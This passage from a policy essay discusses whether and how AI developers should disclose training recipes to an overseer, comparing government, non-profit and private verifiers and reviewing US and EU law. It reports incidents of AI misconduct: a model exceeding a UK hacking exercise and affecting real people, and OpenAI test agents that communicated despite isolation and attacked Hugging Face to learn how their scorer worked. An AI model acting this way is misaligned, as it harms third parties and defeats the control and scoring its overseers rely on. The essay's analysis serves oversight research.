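Leaks through staff moves are harder to prove. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets by hiring former xAI employees, but a federal judge dismissed the case with prejudice in June 2026 (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*). The judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The ruling does not settle how much former employees remember, which no court could easily measure.

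At least one leak at an AI developer came from someone in government. In July 2025, a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration body, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers.

A thief will usually choose the easiest target. If an overseer guards a recipe at least as well as the developer does, disclosure probably adds little risk for any one company, though an overseer holding several recipes is a more attractive target. If the overseer's security is weaker, disclosure could undo the benefit of the developer's own security spending. A disclosure law could therefore require the overseer to pass an independent security test before it receives any files. Until then, the law could limit the overseer to reading rooms and queries at the developer.

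## Who could serve as overseer?

Besides secure computers, an overseer needs the ability to understand what it reads, obtain files that a developer would rather withhold, and report findings that may embarrass a company or a politician. A government agency, a non-profit, or private verifiers accredited by the government could do this work, but none of them is strong in every respect.

| | Government agency | Non-profit body | Accredited private verifiers |
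|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Earns nothing from AI sales, but answers to politicians | Has no shareholders, but may need donors and developers' goodwill | Depends on who chooses and pays them |
| Expertise | Hard to hire at government pay | High, but in a few small teams | Could grow quickly if fees are high |
| Legal power | Can demand files and fine companies | None without a statute or contract | Whatever the statute gives them |
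| Funding | Taxes or compulsory fees | Mostly donations and grants | Developers' fees, paid directly or through a fund |
| Accountability | Courts, the legislature and voters | Its board and its reputation | The agency that can withdraw accreditation |

### What non-profit status leaves open

A body that sells no AI has no products in which to use a developer's recipe, and gains nothing when a model it has examined goes on sale. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a law that required only non-profit status would not rule out others. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a non-profit, but it held about a quarter of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the outside evaluators it invites in should hold no equity in the developer they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or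 operationally, which is a stricter test than non-profit status.

Donors can also influence an overseer's conclusions. A donor may own shares in a developer or want AI development to stop, and a small organisation that relies on that donor could lose funding if it reaches conclusions the donor dislikes. Publishing donors' names would help outsiders allow for this influence, but income that no donor could withdraw would help more.

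Staff also move between overseers and the companies they oversee. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that Congress created in 2002, inspects the work of US accounting firms. One of those firms, KPMG, hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, partly for using this information. A developer that hired an inspector could learn what the overseer was looking for, or what was in a rival's recipe. A mandatory waiting period between the two jobs would reduce this risk, but it would make working for the overseer less attractive to researchers who want to return to industry.

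### A government agency

A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result licensing in practice, as Ball does.

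The public knows little about how the framework operates. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing in early November to release information about it. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the administration regularly prevents frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". An overseer has good reason to keep recipes secret, but if it also keeps its rules secret, outsiders can't tell whether it treats companies alike.

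Fair treatment is a concern because the government is also a customer with its own plans for AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

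The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A training recipe records how a developer influences its models. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no limits on which officials may see a recipe. If the Energy Department had held Anthropic's recipe under that bill this year, it would have had evidence relevant to another department's dispute with the company. The Energy Department also has a military interest of its own, since it maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A statute could forbid the overseer to share recipes with anyone who buys or uses AI for the military, but that would be hard to enforce inside one government.

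Still, only a state can compel disclosure. A non-profit can examine only the developers that invite it, which are probably not the ones that most need examining. xAI went to court rather than publish a summary of its training data, so it is unlikely to volunteer its training recipe. An agency can demand the same files from every developer and fine those that refuse or lie, as the EU's AI Office can within the limits of its statute. The Commerce Department's action in June, whatever its merits, also showed how quickly a government can act when it has the legal power.

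Governments can do the technical work too, and the UK offers a more encouraging example than the US. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 attempts and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published this on 4 August, although it reflected badly on both the model and the institute, which had deliberately left internet access on. AISI no longer leaves it on as standard practice. Evidently, a state body can be both competent and candid, at least where its government lets it publish.

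In the United States, oversight depends heavily on who is in office, as the quick dismissal of CAISI's new head showed. In October, a federal task force under former Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Jay Clayton was working on the government's relationship with developers, according to DiMolfetta. An overseer's rules could therefore change well before a developer finished its next model, unless Congress wrote them into law.

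### A non-profit by invitation

METR has gone furthest in examining developers from within, and it has publicly disagreed with them. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR's next review tested how much difference confidential material makes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers made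 only minor changes in response to its comments.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

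Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overrated the monitoring, which supports showing unpublished evidence to an outsider. The finding gives weaker support for disclosing training recipes, because the reviewers relied on examples Anthropic selected for its own report and did not examine training records.

Anthropic has since let METR see much more. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR published the first results on 5 November in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models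 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic can still require redactions, as it did in the companion study of how much AI was speeding up its research. But under the terms, METR can state whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot check the hidden evidence, but they at least know it exists and how much of the argument depends on it.

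The blogger SE Gyges doubts that any of this amounts to oversight, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

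METR's published criticisms count against the claim that it is too friendly to be useful, but it still has no authority over Anthropic. Anthropic chose to invite METR, sets the terms and could end the arrangement, and nothing obliged the company to act on the criticisms. The team also uses Anthropic's offices and equipment, which creates some of the operational dependence that Anthropic says evaluators should avoid. That dependence is hard to avoid if the material is too sensitive to leave the building. Goyal and colleagues describe a general trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. A legal right of entry would ease this trade-off, because inspectors would have less need to stay on good terms with a company that couldn't send them away.

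### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's most serious incident provides the clearest record of what a non-profit can and cannot do when it works by invitation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking tasks. It intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automated scorer for their tasks worked.

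Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the parties first agreed on two days. The team began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. Each visit substantially changed the researchers' understanding of the attack.

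They could also check how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had sent each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. An overseer could check a developer's training records the same way if it had a second set of records to sample from.

The only outside investigation of the incident covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, and how it arose during training, which is the question a training recipe is most likely to help answer. OpenAI also redacted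 some information about how the main model had been trained and used.

The team could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and had cut off its own researchers' access too. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype that was never intended for release. Requiring developers to preserve models and training records after an incident, and to give investigators controlled access, would prevent a sensible security measure like this from blocking the inquiry.

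Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens each, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run that model. METR's agents made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled them. Using another company's model would avoid that conflict, but could expose OpenAI's files to a rival. An overseer handling recipes would probably need an open-weight model and its own computers to run it on.

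METR took no payment for the investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free OpenAI computing credits, or about $67,000 a day. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the team could process text from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which helped a great deal. This support was generous, and it shows how much a non-profit without its own computing budget depends on the company it is investigating.

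METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They acknowledge that this affected their judgment calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. No law had required OpenAI to give METR access. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not even trigger California's reporting requirement, which covers a narrow set of harms from models' behaviour outside evaluations.

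### Three dismissals at OpenAI

METR also relied on nine OpenAI researchers, who spoke with it in some depth about what they knew of the agents and how they had assembled the data. A dispute in October raised the question of whether employees can safely talk to an outside evaluator.

OpenAI said on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

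The researchers give a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with them. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the three say he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. In a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

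Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because neither side has published the relevant messages. Either way, the case shows a weakness in voluntary oversight. If OpenAI is right, experienced staff broke its rules on sensitive information while working with outsiders, which clearer terms might have prevented. If the researchers are right, people lost their jobs for helping an evaluator. A disclosure law could specify what employees may tell the overseer and protect them when they do. The overseer would then need its own penalties for leaks, because the developer would no longer control where the information went.

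### Private verifiers

A third approach keeps legal power with the government but has private organisations do some or all of the examination. The most detailed version is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many contributors include METR staff and Dean Ball. It proposes that independent auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. Auditors would look at the whole company, including the models it uses only internally.

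Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, for frontier AI generally. They propose the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer, which would require much better methods of checking training records than exist today.

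Depending on the audit, auditors could examine a model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and interview staff. This covers much of what a recipe contains, but the developer would not have to deposit copies. It could show the most sensitive material on its own premises to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement.

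Brundage and colleagues would keep auditors honest by requiring them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation from the auditors, which could be for-profit.

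For-profit firms are already entering the field. In September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity to evaluate AI. Few non-profits could invest that much. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in customers believing AI is safe. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

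### Who chooses and who pays

If developers choose and pay their own examiners, an examiner that finds fault may lose the client. ARI's plan offers the most careful answer to this problem. It covers developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations. At first, government examiners would do all the work, including ongoing supervision modelled on the Federal Reserve's oversight of the largest banks. Private verifiers would join only in areas where officials certified that there were enough qualified ones.

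In the second phase, the government and one verifier chosen by the developer would both examine each type of risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control. In the third, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and the regulator would limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from any one developer. Verifiers and government teams would rotate, and there would be limits on staff moving between them and the developers.

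A marked disagreement between two examinations would prompt a review. Suppose a verifier chosen by the developer reports half of all serious flaws, and an assigned one reports 80%. If their errors are independent, only 10% of these flaws go unreported, and the verifiers disagree about half of them. The second verifier also helps the regulator notice when the first is too lenient. The benefit shrinks if both rely on the same misleading records from the developer.

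Good experimental evidence supports assigning and paying auditors centrally, though it comes from factories. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. In the treated group, auditors were assigned to plants at random and paid from a central pool, and other technicians rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The reforms were introduced together, so the study can't isolate the effect of assignment. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the safety of a training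 recipe.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) provides only part of this protection, since each developer would choose and hire its own licensed verifier. Anthropic's own draft bill leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts it would be better than no bill, because it would override so much state law.

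Under ARI's proposal, only the government could decide whether a developer's safety framework meets federal standards or impose binding penalties. The government would also keep its own examiners in every area, so that officials could repeat a verifier's work and take over if the private market failed. This avoids some of the legal difficulty of giving public power to private bodies. The government would still need a competent agency, even with accredited verifiers. In an emergency, the government could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials went to court, a protection that developers did not have in June.

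If no developer may supply more than a quarter of a private verifier's revenue, a verifier with no other business needs at least four developers as clients. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so such a verifier could learn the secret recipes of most of them. Verifiers could reduce this risk by earning money from other work or by assigning separate staff to each developer, but they would then be less able to compare recipes. A government examiner who visits each developer's reading room could still make those comparisons without taking copies away.

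## Can a government lawfully compel the disclosure?

In the United States, a developer ordered to disclose its training recipe could object that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak, or is too vague about what it must disclose. The first two objections are much stronger against publication than against confidential disclosure to an overseer. xAI has raised all three in a pending challenge to AB 2013, the California law that requires public summaries of training data.

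### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. This definition can cover almost anything inside an AI company. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists architecture, training data and even knowledge of what does not work as examples.

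AI developers rely on trade secret law more than most companies do. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical process produces a model's weights. Patents cover only specific inventions, not abstract ideas. Much of a developer's lead comes from better data selection and technical know-how, which often only trade secret law protects. That protection ends once the public learns the secret.

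The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data on its pesticides to register them. Congress then allowed the agency to publish some of the data and to use it when assessing rivals' products. The Court reasoned that owning a trade secret essentially means being able to exclude others from it, so an owner who can no longer do so has lost the property.

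Monsanto's rights depended on when it had submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so publishing or using data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 the law specified in advance what the agency could do with companies' data, and Monsanto accepted those terms by applying. The Court left the law in force because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards.

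A regulation that destroys all the economic value of a property can be a taking automatically. In other cases, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a dispute over a plan to build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal:

- how much the regulation reduces the property's value;
- how far it upsets expectations that the owner reasonably relied on when investing;
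- the character of the government's action, including whether it resembles a seizure or an ordinary rule for the public good.

The closest precedent for compelling disclosure of a training recipe is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required cigarette makers to report the ingredients of each brand, and could publish them if this might reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court struck down the law as a taking of trade secrets. According to Musser, one of the two judges in the majority found a taking because publication would wipe out the property entirely. The other thought this test applied only to land, but found a taking under *Penn Central*. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets.

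The companies objected to publication. Since 2009, federal law has required them to give the Food and Drug Administration a list of ingredients by brand and quantity, and the agency must keep the trade secrets in it confidential.

Courts sometimes side with the state even when a law lets it publish company secrets. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected a general challenge to an Oregon law on drug prices. That law lets the state publish drug makers' trade secrets when the public interest requires it.

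### Compelled speech and vagueness

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. The government must then show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard.

Courts are more lenient toward rules on commercial speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a rule must directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Under the less demanding test in *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government can require disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to the government's interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

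Much therefore depends on whether a disclosure counts as commercial speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech, because the reports would reveal the companies' opinions on contested subjects. In *Stolfi*, however, the same court treated a required disclosure as commercial speech even though it advertised nothing, because it informed people about an actual or potential purchase. A developer would probably have a weaker case against disclosing where its data came from than against explaining which political answers it rewards.

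A law can also be unconstitutionally vague if a company can't tell what it requires. Vagueness is usually the easiest of the three objections to avoid, because drafters can list the required items.

### xAI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It published a short summary the day after suing but argued that full compliance would expose its secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

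In January xAI asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. It argued that the law was too vague for anyone to follow, took its property and compelled its speech (xAI, 2026). Judge Jesus Bernal refused the request on 4 March. However, PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI established its right to sue, because it had complied only in part and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

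xAI's takings claim failed for lack of detail. The company acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap, but it didn't allege that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret. But he complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company in this position is understandably reluctant to describe a secret in order to prove that it has one, though courts can take such evidence under seal.

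The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech because it helps people choose between models, so he applied the *Central Hudson* test. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information.

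Yet Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence at trial might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the state demanded more than it needed. That possibility wasn't enough for an injunction, which requires a likelihood of success. He found the vagueness claim weak because the law lists its topics and xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

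xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. MLex (2026) summarises its argument that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which the lower court itself had said was insufficient. On this view, Bernal denied the injunction on the speculation that the state might think of a better reason later. xAI also argued, as Popular AI reports, that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect.

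California replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In a brief supporting the state, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compared them to an ingredient label and urged the court to apply *Zauderer*. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which often defends free speech against the government, also sided with California. Its case page, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for a relaxed standard for laws that help the public get accurate information about products.

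At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A court could uphold a requirement to disclose a short summary without answering that question, but it would have to answer it when considering a full recipe. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force while the lower court waited. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the ruling cannot settle the whole case. However, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry the ruling's reasoning could undermine other AI transparency laws.

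### A public summary or a confidential recipe

xAI struggled to show that a summary would reveal a secret. A developer that had to hand over its code, data mixture and scoring rules would have little trouble showing this. On the other hand, it would keep most of their value if the overseer kept them confidential. The table applies the tests to both versions.

| Legal question | Public summary | Confidential handover of data and recipe |
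|---|---|---|
| Does it include trade secrets? | Few, if the summary stays general. Favours the government | Many. Favours the developer |
| How much value does the developer lose? | All the value of any secret it reveals, but it may reveal none | Little, unless the overseer leaks or shares the material. Favours the government |
| What could the developer expect? | Depends on what the law was when it invested | The same, but a promise of secrecy also limits what the government can do later |
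| What is the character of the rule? | Consumer information, which some people may not need | A safety inspection, which is easier to justify if it finds dangers |
| Does it compel speech? | Yes, to the public | Less clearly, if the overseer asks only for existing files |

Confidential disclosure to an overseer is probably easier to defend against a takings claim than publication, even though it covers far more secrets. In *Monsanto*, the takings problem came from what the EPA could do with the data after receiving it, not from its demand for the data. But a confidential route could weaken the case for requiring publication. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, thinks it plausible that disclosure to regulators would serve part of the public interest in AB 2013. xAI could use this to argue that publication is more extensive than necessary.

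Takings problems could arise even if the overseer kept disclosures secret, because *Monsanto* also covered the agency's use of one company's data to benefit a rival. If one developer's recipe contained a better way to prevent reward hacking and an overseer told other developers to adopt it, the first developer could claim compensation even though the public never saw the method. Warning developers about a mistake carries less risk, because the overseer can describe the mistake without revealing a valuable technique.

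The drafters could reduce this risk by saying in advance what the overseer may share or publish. Musser suggests that a legislature which doesn't promise secrecy will find it easier to publish later. But some scholars think the government can't make a company surrender its property in exchange for permission to do business. The Supreme Court gave them some support in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where it described a licence to sell dangerous pesticides as a special benefit but refused to treat the ordinary right to sell raisins in the same way. No court has decided whether permission to sell a frontier model would count as a special benefit.

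A developer that wins a takings claim usually gets money. If the law were federal, like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the developer could sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, so a judge would be unlikely to block the whole law on this ground. The compensation could still be very large if a published recipe could save a rival a billion dollars. States need to provide their own route to compensation, which Massachusetts failed to do for tobacco companies. Musser recommends arbitration, which the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto*.

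Keeping disclosures confidential helps less against a compelled-speech challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online companies assess how their services might expose children to harm and give the reports to the attorney general on request. The court found this requirement probably unconstitutional, even though the reports went to an official rather than the public. A law that requires developers to hand over existing code, data and logs would be safer than one that makes them give their opinion of how dangerous their models are.

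The Fourth Amendment may also limit compulsory requests for files, because they can count as searches. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotel owners must have a chance to challenge a demand for guest records before the city punishes them for refusing. A developer facing the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's daily fines would want the same chance to ask a judge whether a request for its training data was reasonable. An expedited hearing could provide this.

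### Models already released

AB 2013 applies to models released since the start of 2022, including some that few people still use. The law firm Jones Walker thinks this strengthens the takings claim, because developers invested in those models without knowing they would have to disclose anything. Hattingh adds that California can describe disclosure as a condition of selling in the state, but a company can't go back and decline to sell a model it released years ago.

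He still doubts that xAI could reasonably have expected AI to stay unregulated. California already required disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and there was no long tradition of legal protection for summaries of AI training data. *Monsanto* supports this reasoning. The Court found no taking of data submitted before 1972 because the law did not yet guarantee its secrecy.

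A developer would have a stronger objection to disclosing an old recipe. Companies have long relied on the law to protect detailed methods of production, and in *Philip Morris* the court inferred an expectation of secrecy from a similar tradition. Confidential disclosure would upset that expectation less than publication, but it would not remove the objection.

Lawmakers could apply the full duty to models whose training begins after the law passes, and to older ones that the developer still sells. For retired models, they could require only that the developer keep its records, so an overseer could request them after an incident. Open-weight models don't fit this division well, because their developers can't retire them.

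### Giving the files to a non-profit

The Constitution also limits how much public power Congress can give to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding wages and hours for the rest. But private bodies may assist an agency that stays in charge. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court allowed a non-profit company to help run a telecommunications subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission makes the decisions.

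Under that approach, an agency would demand a recipe, the non-profit would examine it and report, and the agency would decide whether to impose a fine or delay a release. Giving the non-profit the final say would be legally risky. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA, the private non-profit that polices US stockbrokers, probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision.

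Congress could create a new non-profit overseer, as it did with the accounting board that inspects US audit firms. But when an audit firm challenged that board, the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and struck down a rule that made its members unusually hard to dismiss. Setting up the overseer as a non-profit therefore wouldn't guarantee its independence from the president.

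Under the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who disclose a company's secrets without legal authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from public requests. These protections would partly fill the confidentiality gap in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but the criminal penalty does not ordinarily apply to a non-profit's staff.

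The Toxic Substances Control Act applies the same criminal penalties for leaks to contractors who receive confidential chemical data as it does to federal employees, and an AI law could do the same for a non-profit's researchers. A contract could add damages for a leak, but a small research organisation could never pay what a frontier recipe is worth. A binding duty of confidentiality would also help protect the developer's trade secrets, because information shared in confidence normally remains a trade secret.

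### Developers' own redactions

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but both exempt trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI describes SB 53's exemption as a "safety valve" that can reduce the state's exposure to takings claims. The drawback is that the developer decides what to redact.

Hattingh examined the two bills in Lawfare before either became law, along with similar bills in Michigan and Illinois. He imagined a developer with a new safety test that a competitor could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. A developer could also hide embarrassing information by calling it a trade secret, since the bills gave nobody a clear procedure for contesting the claim. All the bills except California's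 let the attorney general request an unredacted copy, but they didn't specify what the attorney general could do with it.

Hattingh also sees a longer-term risk. Exempting trade secrets can protect a transparency law from a takings claim, but if these laws always exempt them, developers may come to expect this protection. Courts may then treat that expectation as reasonable when a later law demands more disclosure, which could make the later law more vulnerable to a takings claim.

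He proposes barring developers from redacting information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and letting the state challenge redactions. The first change is risky because Massachusetts lost the tobacco case over a similar power to publish for public health, though *Stolfi* offers some support in the Ninth Circuit. The second could work without publishing the redacted information. The developer would send an unredacted copy to an official, who would check each redaction claim and ask for a clearer public version where possible.

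### The European Union

EU law leaves more room for compulsory disclosure. The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, but allows proportionate limits on both. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 does not override laws that require companies, in the public interest, to reveal secrets to the public or to authorities.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials who receive such material to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to secure the data they collect. They may request only what is strictly necessary for their work, which would make it hard to routinely demand all of a developer's training data. The duty of confidentiality also covers outsiders who help apply the Act, such as independent experts the AI Office appoints to evaluate a model.

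Officials must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This limits the damage from a later breach, but it could prevent the AI Office from keeping old recipes in case a new test reveals a problem. Requiring the developer to keep the recipes would avoid this conflict.

The EU's highest court has also ruled, in a related field, that a company cannot decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check, and the credit company cited trade secrecy when she asked how the check had led to the refusal. The court held that a company making such a claim must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

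## How the disclosure laws in force have worked

The EU AI Act is the closest existing law to the proposal, because it lets a public body demand confidential information about how developers train their models. It also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, as California's AB 2013 does. The EU requirements took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, so there is some evidence of what companies do with and without the threat of a fine.

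### What EU law makes developers document

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what it must contain, including:

- the architecture and the number of weights;
- the training methods and the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
- what the developer designed the model to optimise for;
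- the type and origin of the data, how much there is, and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it;
- the computing power and time that training took.

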